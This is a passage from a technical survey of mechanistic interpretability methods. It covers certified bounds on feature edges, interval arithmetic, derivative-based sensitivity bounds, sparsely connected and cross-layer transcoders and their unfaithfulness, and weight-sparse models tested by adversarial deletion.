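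They also applied all the masks at once, so that errors could build up from layer to layer. With moderate masking, the models predicted text almost as well as before. As the masks tightened, choosing components separately for each neuron was no longer better than keeping the most variable components for all of them. The advantage disappeared when the masks kept between 10% and 5% of components in the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15% in the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% in Qwen, where the masks covered both sums in each gated neuron.

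The single-neuron tests use the normalization factor from the unmasked model, and that factor depends on every component. A component outside the selected set can therefore still affect the neuron by changing the factor, and these tests would not detect that effect.

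## Bounding an input's effect over a whole range

Resampling tests a graph only at the inputs a researcher happens to draw, so a rare combination with a large effect can always escape it. A bound on the derivative over a whole region leaves no such gap. Suppose the inputs range over a box, the output has no jumps, and the slope in each ignored input $j$ never exceeds $B_j$ in absolute value anywhere in the box. By the mean value inequality, the earlier bound on the combined effect of ignored edges then holds with $B_j$ in place of the common threshold. Moving these inputs by amounts $\delta_j$ inside the box changes the output by at most

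$$\sum_j B_j\, |\delta_j|$$

This holds for large and joint changes, whatever the distribution of the inputs and however strongly they are correlated.

Finding $B_j$ is the hard part, because the largest slope in a sample does not bound the slope over the whole range. Zhang and Wang had this problem with a related quantity, the rate at which the Hessian changes along each patch. They estimated it by probing the Hessian at three points, and the error bound they built from the estimate failed for 18% of component–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 5% in Gemma-2-2B.

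### Passing intervals through a ReLU layer

Interval arithmetic gives a real bound. It replaces each number in the calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. Take the layer

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1) + 0.1\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

with both inputs between 0 and 1. At $(0.2, 0.2)$ the second neuron's pre-activation is −0.6, so the neuron is off and the slope of $y$ in $x_2$ is 0. Bounding that slope over the whole box takes three steps:

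1. Find the range of the pre-activation. Over the box, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ runs from −1 to 1.
2. Find the range of the neuron's slope. The neuron can be off or on, so its slope lies between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply by the weights into and out of the neuron, which are 1 and 0.1. The slope of $y$ in $x_2$ lies between 0 and 0.1.

Moving $x_2$ anywhere in its range therefore changes $y$ by at most 0.1. The bound is exact here, since raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 at $x_1 = 1$ raises $y$ from 1 to 1.1.

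The contributions of multiple neurons add up. A neuron whose pre-activation stays negative contributes nothing, one whose pre-activation stays positive contributes a fixed amount, and one whose pre-activation can change sign contributes an interval. For a smooth activation function, the range of its slope replaces the 0-to-1 interval. For example, if a GeLU neuron's pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1, its slope ranges from −0.083 to 1.083.

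In a deeper network, the slope from earlier layers is also an interval. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) multiplies the endpoints of the two intervals in all four combinations and uses the smallest and largest products as bounds. *RecurJac* (2018) recursively computes lower and upper bounds for every entry of a network's Jacobian.

### Why the intervals are often too wide

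Interval arithmetic can overestimate an input's effect because it treats the neurons' slopes as independent. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$ is zero everywhere, and so is its derivative, because the two neurons switch together and their slopes cancel. But if $x$ runs from −1 to 1, each term has a slope between 0 and 1, and subtracting one interval from the other gives a derivative between −1 and 1. Since the input range has length 2, this bound allows the output to change by up to 2.

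This happens on a large scale in real layers. The interval for a Jacobian entry is as wide as the sum of the absolute contributions from neurons that can switch. In the earlier example of 4,096 neurons that each contribute 0.001 with a random sign, the interval runs from about −2 to 2 if all of them can switch, although the entry would typically be about 0.06. A researcher using a threshold of 0.01 could not certify that the edge is absent, even if the true slope stayed below the threshold throughout the box.

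Splitting the region tightens the bound. If we cut the range of $x$ at zero, both neurons are off for negative $x$ and on for positive $x$, so the difference is exactly zero on each side. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) uses tighter bounds than *RecurJac* for each nonlinear step, then splits the region to tighten them further.

The number of pieces grows quickly, though. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026) checks whether a network's output always moves in the required direction when one input rises. Its derivative bound is exact on any piece where no neuron switches. But in networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 64 neurons, almost every neuron could switch somewhere in the full box, and an exact solver did not finish within 90 seconds per check. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, counted pieces in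 a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters. Across 220,738 sampled inputs, the 256 neurons of the first MLP showed 67,313 different on-off patterns, and those of the second showed 145,834. The second count is about two thirds of the sample size, so many more patterns probably remained unseen.

The amount of computation depends heavily on how many features move. When only one moves, each neuron's pre-activation changes linearly and crosses zero at most once, so a ReLU layer with 4,096 neurons has at most 4,096 switching points. If the output is a score before TopK, evaluating it at those points and at the ends of the range gives its exact maximum and minimum, which turns the single-feature sweep into a proof for that token. When two features move, the range can split into 8.4 million linear pieces. When all 32 active features move, there are too many pieces to check them all.

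### Circuits certified over a region of inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound the difference between a network and a circuit without using the Jacobian. They set every component outside the circuit to zero. The guarantee covers every input that differs from one of three reference images by at most a small $\epsilon$ in each value. For all of these inputs, the circuit's score for the correct class must stay within a stated tolerance of the full network's score.

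To prove this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verification program called α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two outputs. The search starts with the full network and goes through its components one at a time, removing each one if the program can still prove the guarantee without it.

The table compares the certified circuits with those from an ordinary search that checks only the three reference images. The fourth column gives the share of ordinary circuits that met the guarantee over the whole region. The sizes are averages.

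| Network's task | Components | Ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that hold | Certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits (MNIST), $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Runway images (TaxiNet), $\epsilon = 0.005$ | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), $\epsilon = 0.001$ | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 min |
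| Objects (CIFAR-10), $\epsilon = 0.015$ | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 min |

The ordinary search took less than a second. Its low success rates show that three images are too few to establish a circuit over a region. Hadad and colleagues did not run a search using many perturbed images, so their results don't show whether it would have failed too.

The networks are also tiny (the one for digits has 10,479 parameters). Wider regions leave little sparsity. When $\epsilon$ rises from 0.01 to 0.05 on digits, the certified circuit grows to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, and finding it takes 28 minutes. Either the network needs nearly all its neurons over that region, or the verification program could not prove within the 45 seconds allowed for each query that a smaller circuit works.

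Hadad and colleagues also certify a property closer to the claim that edges are absent. They let the ignored components take any joint values that the network could produce over the region, rather than setting them to zero, and require the circuit's output on the reference images to stay within the tolerance. This is a worst-case version of the resampling test. On digits, only 58% of circuits found by zeroing met this standard, while all the certified circuits did. The certified circuits were also slightly smaller, with 17 neurons instead of 20. On CIFAR-10, however, the certified circuits kept 66 of the 72 filters and took an hour and a half to find.

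A search that removes components one at a time can stop too early. Suppose a circuit takes the exclusive or of three components, which compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Removing any one component makes the output wrong, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves it right. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem if it certifies both properties together, the patching region contains the input region, and any values of some components can occur with any values of the others. The last condition applies the requirement that inputs fill a box to internal activations, and correlated neurons will usually violate it.

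### Certificates for larger language models

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that provable work on circuits still uses small models because verification is hard to scale. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) handle GPT-2 by certifying a narrower property. They prove that an attention head keeps the same strongest target when each entry of the token embeddings changes by at most $\epsilon$.

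They tested two heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier work had identified as detecting repeated names. At $\epsilon = 0.0005$, the first head passed on all 60 prompts and the second passed on only one. The second head attended to the expected token on only 36 of the 60 unchanged prompts, so part of the difference was visible without a certificate.

These regions are far smaller than the changes that matter for a sparse graph. Even an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token swap. The bounds are also loose in larger models. On GPT-2 Medium, the method certified 41% of cases, although a search for counterexamples found none in 91% of cases. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

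For deeper layers, the reported results depend on a linearization error that Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but they have not proven that the estimate always holds. Their method also has a proven fallback bound, which was at least 75 times larger than the sampled estimate on a small synthetic transformer.

Another approach is to change the model until it is easy to verify. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) took a GPT-2-sized model with piecewise-linear activations, removed its normalization layers and replaced the attention heads in the circuit with short symbolic programs. A three-edge circuit for closing quotation marks then passed exact checks on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. This result applies only to the modified model on those prompts. The paper's only guarantee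 over a continuous range concerns the vector just before the output step, where the remaining computation is linear. On a similar task with brackets, the circuit matched the model exactly only when it kept all 144 attention heads.

### Guarantees about the dataset

A certificate can instead cover changes to the examples that researchers used to find the circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run an existing search method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep the components it selects in more than 95% of them. In their main vision experiments, each subset omits any given example with probability 0.6.

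If someone adds, deletes or replaces $r$ examples, a random subset omits all the affected examples with probability $0.6^r$, and the search then runs on the same data as before. The edits can therefore change a component's selection rate by at most $1 - 0.6^r$. One edit can lower the rate by at most 0.4, so a rate above 95% stays above 55%, still a majority. Two edits could lower it to 31%, so the certificate covers only one. Because the rates are estimated from 1,000 subsets, the certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

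Anani and colleagues state a stronger result, that the decision to include the component does not change, but the argument doesn't support it. Suppose the search selects a component whenever the subset contains at least one of six particular examples. Its selection rate is $1 - 0.6^6 = 95.3\%$, which is enough to include it under the 95% rule. Deleting one of the six lowers the rate to 92.2%, so the component is excluded, even though a majority of subsets still select it.

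This kind of certificate takes much less computation. Producing it took about 2.4 times as long as running the search once, because the subsets share most of the computation. The method worked on GPT-2 Small and full-sized image classifiers. On a task where GPT-2 names the recipient of a gift, the certified circuit had 58% fewer edges than the ordinary one at the same accuracy.

But it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the dataset. In the selector with 15 address bits, a search based on Jacobians would never select the edge from a data value whose address doesn't appear in the sample. Adding one token with the missing address would put the edge in about 40% of the subsets, still a minority. The edge therefore stays out of the circuit and the certificate is valid, although the layer uses the edge. Hadad and colleagues' guarantee covers unseen inputs near the reference images, but not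 a change of reference images.

### Bounding the average effect

When worst-case bounds are too loose, a bound on the average effect may still be useful. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices* (Sobol’ and Kucherenko, 2009) proved the bound given earlier, $V_j \le \nu_j/\pi^2$, for independent inputs uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Here $\nu_j$ is the mean squared partial derivative of the output with respect to $x_j$, and $V_j$ is the total-effect index of $x_j$ times the output's variance.

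For $f(x) = x$, the variance is $1/12$, or 0.083. The slope is 1 everywhere, so the bound is $1/\pi^2$, or 0.101.

The constant comes from the Poincaré inequality for functions of one variable. With the other inputs fixed, the output minus its average over $x_j$ is a sum of waves $a_m \cos(m\pi x_j)$ with $m = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Differentiating multiplies the size of each wave by $m\pi$, which is at least $\pi$, so the mean squared slope is at least $\pi^2$ times the variance. Averaging over the other inputs gives the bound. The bound is exact for a single wave with $m = 1$, so no smaller constant would work.

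Sobol’ and Kucherenko also prove that if the slope never exceeds $C$ in absolute value, then $V_j \le C^2/12$, so an interval bound on the slope also bounds the variance. In the two-input layer above, $C$ is 0.1 for $x_2$, which gives a bound of 0.00083. The neuron is on in half the box, so the mean squared slope is 0.005, which gives a tighter bound of 0.00051. The true value is 0.00033, about 0.4% of the output's variance.

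The bound is especially useful when summed over all the ignored inputs. In the selector, the mean squared slopes of the 32,768 data values are each tiny but sum to 1, so together the data values could cause a variance of up to 0.101. If they are independent and uniform, they cause a variance of 0.083.

A large bound, however, does not show that an input matters. For $f(x) = x^{20}$, the steep slope near $x = 1$ raises the bound to 1.04, although the variance is only 0.022. Sobol’ and Kucherenko give an example where two inputs have the same total-effect index, 0.289, but bounds of 0.354 and 0.938.

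The theorem also concerns the true mean squared slope, which a sample can badly underestimate. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 over a thousandth of its input's range and is flat elsewhere. The mean squared slope is 1,000, but 500 random points all miss the rise 61% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) instead adds up certified bounds over small subregions, which gives guaranteed bounds on the integral, and therefore on the average. This requires splitting the region again.

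### Which conditions TopK features break

The bound holds only if the output has no jumps, the inputs are independent, and each input has a suitable distribution. Features from TopK SAEs meet none of these conditions.

The jumps are the easiest to deal with, because using each output feature's score before TopK removes them.

The input features cannot be independent, because TopK forces a feature to zero whenever 32 others are active. *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (Heredia, 2026) extends the bound to inputs that form separate blocks, with dependence allowed within a block but not between blocks. This extension doesn't help here, because the limit of 32 active features makes every feature depend on the others, so the whole dictionary is one block. A bound for that block covers the output's entire variance and doesn't separate the features' individual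 effects.

The inequality can also fail because of how a single feature is distributed. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* gives the example of an input spread evenly over two intervals, 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. A smooth function can equal 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, rising only in the gap between them. Its slope is then zero at every value the input takes, but its variance is 0.25, so no constant makes the inequality true. TopK features can have the same kind of gap, because they are zero on most tokens and an active feature has to be large enough to rank in the top 32. Removing an active feature moves its value across the gap, where the data contain no slopes to average. Relabelling the values so that they are evenly spread doesn't help, because the function then jumps where the gap was.

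A researcher can make these conditions hold by choosing the input distribution. For example, they could take the 32 features active on a token, draw each independently and uniformly between 0 and 5, and average the squared slopes of the output scores before TopK. On a range of length 5, the bound becomes $25\,\nu_j/\pi^2$, so a feature with a root-mean-square slope of 0.01 contributes a standard deviation of at most about 0.016. But most of these combinations will never occur in text. For a claim about real text, the resampling test is better because it doesn't need slopes.

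## Building the sparse graph and running it

Bounds over a whole range are too loose or too slow for large models. A more practical test is to delete every edge that the analysis calls absent, run what is left, and see whether it still behaves like the original. The test has four steps:

1. Fix one set of edges, using one sample of text.
2. Compute every output feature from only the inputs connected to it, with a constant, such as the average value, in place of the others.
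3. Pass the results to the rest of the model and compare its predictions with the original's on new text.
4. Remove or change a feature in both versions and compare them again.

Testing on new text can reveal edges that matter only on rare inputs, as in the selector, and interventions can show when a graph produces the right outputs by the wrong computation.

An MLP has no separate edges to delete, because the neurons that connect one pair of features also connect other pairs. A researcher could run the MLP once for each output feature, with a different set of inputs each time, but with Pythia-410m's dictionary that would take 65,536 runs per token. Researchers usually train a substitute for the MLP in which each edge is a single number.

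### Transcoders with learned connections

A cross-layer transcoder replaces all of a model's MLPs at once. Each feature reads the model's activation vector at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. Later features read the sum of what earlier features have written, so the direct connection from feature $j$ to a later feature $i$ is a fixed number, the virtual weight

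$$V_{ij} = e_i \cdot d_j$$

where $e_i$ is the later feature's encoder vector and $d_j$ is the total that feature $j$ has written before feature $i$ reads it.

In an ordinary transcoder almost all these weights are non-zero. A sparsely connected transcoder multiplies each one by a mask entry $M_{ij}$ that is either 0 or 1. Leaving out biases and normalization,

$$F_i = \phi\Big(\sum_j M_{ij} V_{ij} F_j\Big)$$

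Each connection has a learned number and stays in the graph if the sigmoid of that number exceeds 0.5. This threshold has no useful gradient, so training uses the sigmoid's gradient instead. An L1 penalty pushes these on/off masks towards zero. The masks are the same for every input, so two features are either always connected or never connected, but in a Jacobian SAE the connections can differ from token to token.

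The transcoder has two forward passes, and training uses both. In the ordinary pass, every feature takes the original model's activations as input. In the sparsely connected pass, which runs layer by layer, each feature receives only the contributions of the earlier features connected to it. Without the ordinary pass, errors in the first layers would corrupt all later layers and make early training unstable. The transcoder would also be more likely to learn a different computation from the original model's.

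In an early experiment on the six-layer Pythia-70m, reconstruction error fell as the number of connections rose, but it remained high. In a run with a median of about 100 connections per live feature, many features and connections made sense. One feature responded to capitalized words after *of* and had 169 connections. The experimenter doubted that the graph gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary dictionary, but had not compared the two.

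Many features died, meaning they never activated. The masks were probably not the main cause, because a similar number died in ordinary dictionaries trained the same way. However, more features died in the sparsely connected pass.

Errors also compounded from layer to layer, because even with every connection kept, the sparsely connected pass leaves out whatever the dictionaries fail to reconstruct. To measure the error from deleting edges, a researcher should therefore compare the sparse graph with the same pass at full connectivity as well as with the original model.

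The graph also relies on attention patterns and normalization factors from the original model, so it has no edges for influence that passes through them. Every feature has a direct, dense connection to the token's original embedding, which in Pythia-70m is a vector of 512 numbers. A feature with 100 counted connections can therefore depend on many more than 100 inputs.

Within these limits, a masked edge contributes exactly zero on every input. Weak edges can add up, but any number of masked edges still contributes nothing, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a threshold. But this zero is a property of the substitute, and it is evidence about the original model only if the substitute computes its outputs in the same way.

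### A transcoder that memorizes a data point

That condition is mechanistic faithfulness. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting, where different algorithms produce the same sorted list. A transcoder has less room to diverge from the model's algorithm because it has to match the model's activations after every layer, but Olah's toy model shows that it can still diverge within one layer.

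The layer to imitate computes the absolute value of each input, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i) = |x_i|$$

In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data with a sparsity penalty recovers the two neurons almost exactly.

Olah then mixed in copies of one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. When these made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature:

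$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

A memorizing feature detects $p$ and writes $p$, whereas the original layer treats $p$ like any other input. The correct solution needs three active features at $p$ and the memorized one needs only one, so memorizing lowers the sparsity penalty. Whether such features form depends on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

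The table gives the first three coordinates for $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, assuming that no other feature is active near $p$.

| Input | True output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

At $p$ the outputs agree exactly, so adding more copies of $p$ to the test data would only make the transcoder look better. The Jacobians there differ:

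$$J_{\text{layer}}(p) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}(p) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer has three edges and the transcoder has nine. Here the penalty on active features made the graph of dependences denser.

### The Jacobian as a function of the input

Olah argues that a single layer's Jacobian, taken as a function over all data points, comes close to describing its mechanism. For a ReLU layer,

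$$J(x) = \sum_{n \text{ on at } x} o_n r_n^\top$$

where $r_n$ holds neuron $n$'s input weights and $o_n$ its output weights. The weights themselves are not a unique description, because we can reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights, without changing what the layer does. The Jacobian stays the same under these changes. It also records which neurons are on together at each data point. When an input crosses the boundary where one neuron switches on, the Jacobian changes by exactly $o_n r_n^\top$, so the Jacobians on either side reveal that neuron's contribution.

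A Jacobian at one point contains far less information. At $x = 1$, the slope of $|x|$ is 1, the same as the slope of $y = x$. Telling the two functions apart requires another measurement, such as the slope at $x = -1$.

Even the Jacobian at every input doesn't always determine the mechanism. The layer $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ computes $y = x$ with two neurons, and its slope is 1 on both sides of zero, the same as the slope of a direct connection with no neurons. On a connected region, the Jacobian of a continuous layer determines the function up to a constant, but it can't distinguish two ways of computing the same function.

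### Jacobian matching

If a wrong Jacobian is a sign of a wrong mechanism, training can penalize the difference. Olah calls this Jacobian matching. The penalty is

$$\| J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \|_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between entries. At $p$, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6.

Computing two full Jacobians for every training example would be extremely expensive. But if $A$ is the difference between them and $v$ is a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

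$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Av\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,[v^\top A^\top A\, v] = \text{tr}(A^\top A) = \|A\|_F^2$$

so training can multiply each Jacobian by one random vector, which takes about as much work as a single backward pass. In the example, let each of the first three entries of $v$ be +1 or −1 at random. For $(1, 1, 1)$, the two products are $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(3, 3, 3)$, and the squared difference is 12. It is also 12 for $(-1, -1, -1)$ and 4 for the other six combinations, giving an average of 6.

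In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorized feature, but the features for the three coordinates of $p$ remained slightly rotated from their correct directions.

One of the two difficulties Olah expects is that a transcoder can change its gradient through features with large weights and very negative biases. For example, $0.01 \cdot \text{ReLU}(100x - 99.99)$ has a slope of 1 at $x = 1$, but the feature's activation is only 0.01, so an L1 penalty on activations hardly affects it. A penalty that comes closer to counting active features helps.

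Superposition is the other difficulty. If the model spreads one feature over 10 neurons that are also used for other features, activating that feature also activates parts of the other features' computations. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the rest. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would reproduce the small components too, so some mismatch may be desirable. The note is explicitly preliminary, and its experiments use only the toy model.

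### Transcoders for real language models

The Jacobians of public transcoders and real MLPs have a low similarity, about 0.3 on Gemma 3 4B. This may be only because the number of active features limits the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by keeping only as many of the MLP's own neurons as the transcoder had active features. In late layers, the Jacobian from these neurons was more similar to the full MLP's Jacobian than the transcoder's was, by 0.1 to 0.2. The limit on active features therefore doesn't explain the whole mismatch.

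They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both members of a pair. If the rest described the layer's mechanism, we would expect more of them to appear in both.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear correction to the pruned neurons' output and found that the neurons then preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the layer's output worse. The two measures can disagree because part of the layer's output may have little influence on the predictions, so a test of a sparse graph should report both.

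A cleaner test uses a model whose true computation is known. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), each MLP output is by design a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's vectors had a 52.6% higher average cosine similarity to the true ones than an SAE's did. This supports using transcoders instead of SAEs to study computation, but a relative gain doesn't show that the transcoder's vectors are close to the true ones.

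### Cross-layer transcoders that skip steps

Cross-layer transcoders have more room to diverge, because a feature in the first layer can write directly to the outputs of later ones. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand to test whether this happens. Its four inputs are +1 or −1, and it computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

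which is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

The second layer computes $i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$. Each true XOR adds 1 to the sum, so $i$ is 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

A cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, using about two active features per input in the first layer and none in the second. Only eight features ever activated. Four detected the four input combinations that make the expression true and wrote the final answer directly, and the other four detected when one of the XORs was false. The transcoder had turned a two-step computation into a lookup table. A per-layer transcoder, whose features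 can write only to their own layer, was just as accurate, and its second layer correctly read the four intermediate values.

We can see the difference by intervening on $e$. At $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$, $d = -1$, the network has $e = g = 1$ and $i = 1$. If we remove $e$ from the second layer's input, the sum falls to 1 and $i$ becomes 0. The transcoder's graph has no edge from $e$ to $i$, so it predicts no change in $i$.

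The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. TopK limits only the number of active features, so an active feature can write to more layers without using up more of the limit. Other versions concatenate all of a feature's decoder vectors and penalize the length of the result. Writing with strength 1 to each of four layers then gives a penalty of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas using a separate feature for each layer would give 4. Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing the sum of the decoder vectors' individual lengths instead. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers.

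Some evidence suggests that the same thing happens in real models. On GPT-2 Small, cross-layer transcoders had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

Lange and colleagues also examined how Gemma 2 2B predicts the word *sell* in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, with a smaller contribution from memorization. The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorization. The verb features seem to be real, since they responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and to none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed the model's answer from *sell* to *selling*. But nobody knows the true circuit, so the cross-layer account of this prompt could still be right.

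Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two public cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the model, with correlations ranging from −0.59 to −0.93.

One reader objected that the toy result would be more convincing with an input, such as a non-binary one, on which the transcoder gave the wrong output, because unfaithfulness matters to this reader only when it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Lange and colleagues welcomed the test but replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement, since two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still work differently. Another reader asked why the circuit matters if a single layer could solve the whole task. Lange and colleagues answered that the transcoder is meant to explain how this network solves it. Removing $e$ shows why faithfulness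 matters in practice even when the outputs agree on all natural inputs, because someone who edits the model using the transcoder's graph will get the wrong result.

Sparsely connected transcoders could have the same problem, since they are also cross-layer transcoders. The mask penalty may make it worse, because it penalizes connections between features but not the dense connection to the embedding. The list of edges could then be short because the transcoder skips steps.

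### Models trained with sparse weights

Training the model itself to be sparse avoids the need for a substitute. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries kept over the first half of training. They describe the model's circuits as global rather than dependent on the data point. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a note on the project, calls the resulting certainty about the interactions the method's big advantage.

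A zero weight removes the direct connection between two neurons for every input, but in these models one neuron can still affect the other indirectly. The normalization step divides all entries by a shared factor, which a change in one neuron can alter. At many points the models also keep only the largest quarter of the values, so one neuron can displace another from that quarter.

The circuits helped Gao and colleagues correctly predict errors on new inputs, which is a demanding test. One model averages an open-bracket signal over the preceding text to determine whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two. From this mechanism, they predicted that a long list would lower the average and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise it. Both changes caused errors in the full model, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

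Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The circuits in these models are also connected to the rest of the model. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections in total, and the task uses 9 of them. In the bracket circuit, six central channels have 283 connections.

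To apply the method to an existing ordinary model, they trained a sparse model alongside it, with bridges that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This is preliminary evidence that the two models use corresponding information, but it doesn't show that the ordinary model computes sparsely.

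### Deletion can create a new circuit

Fixed zero weights don't guarantee that a smaller circuit extracted from the model is faithful. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the extraction on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The search chooses which nodes to keep by minimizing task error, so it can select any circuit that solves the task, even one the model doesn't use.

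Drori gave the search a nonsensical task, in which a sentence about a girl had to continue with *when* and one about a boy with *is*. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing *she* or *he* needed only about 10. In one circuit for the real task, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, although in the full model the same head attends strongly to the name.

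Many circuits also behaved differently from the full model on new inputs. One task was to complete sentences such as *when leo went to the shop, mia urged* with a pronoun for the person named first. The search used only examples with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the required accuracy on the original examples, but many of their circuits almost always failed on same-gender names.

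These results concern the search method, not weight-sparse training. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used average values, which may give more faithful circuits. Normalization is another cause, because it amplifies what remains after a deletion, so a few nodes can produce an answer that originally needed many. Fixing the normalization factors at their original values made the circuits much larger. It improved performance on same-gender names in one model and worsened it in another.

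### Deleting every combination

Deleting all the supposedly unimportant parts together tests only one combination, and their effects may cancel, as with the two copies of $x_1$ in the exclusive-or circuit. A stricter test keeps the chosen edges and deletes different subsets of the others, including subsets selected to do the most damage.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) built this requirement into training. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. A second network predicts which pieces matter at each token. Training then fully or partly deletes the others, in random combinations and in combinations that an optimizer finds to increase the error.

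About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. The loss rose to 2.84 with random partial deletions and to 2.94 with every unimportant piece fully deleted. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs, their method gave a better trade-off between sparsity and prediction loss than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders with standard training. It no longer had a clear advantage when all the methods used the same training objective, but the transcoders overfitted more to the objective they were trained on.

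The worst-case deletions did far more damage. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model's predictions after the optimizer searched for a harmful combination of deletions.

| Optimization steps | KL divergence |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable. An optimizer with enough freedom can combine many tiny, unstructured effects into a large one, which could break even a faithful account. They limit this by making the optimizer choose one pattern of deletions for a whole batch of text. A sparse graph's score on this test therefore means little unless the researcher reports how long the optimizer searched and which deletions it could make.
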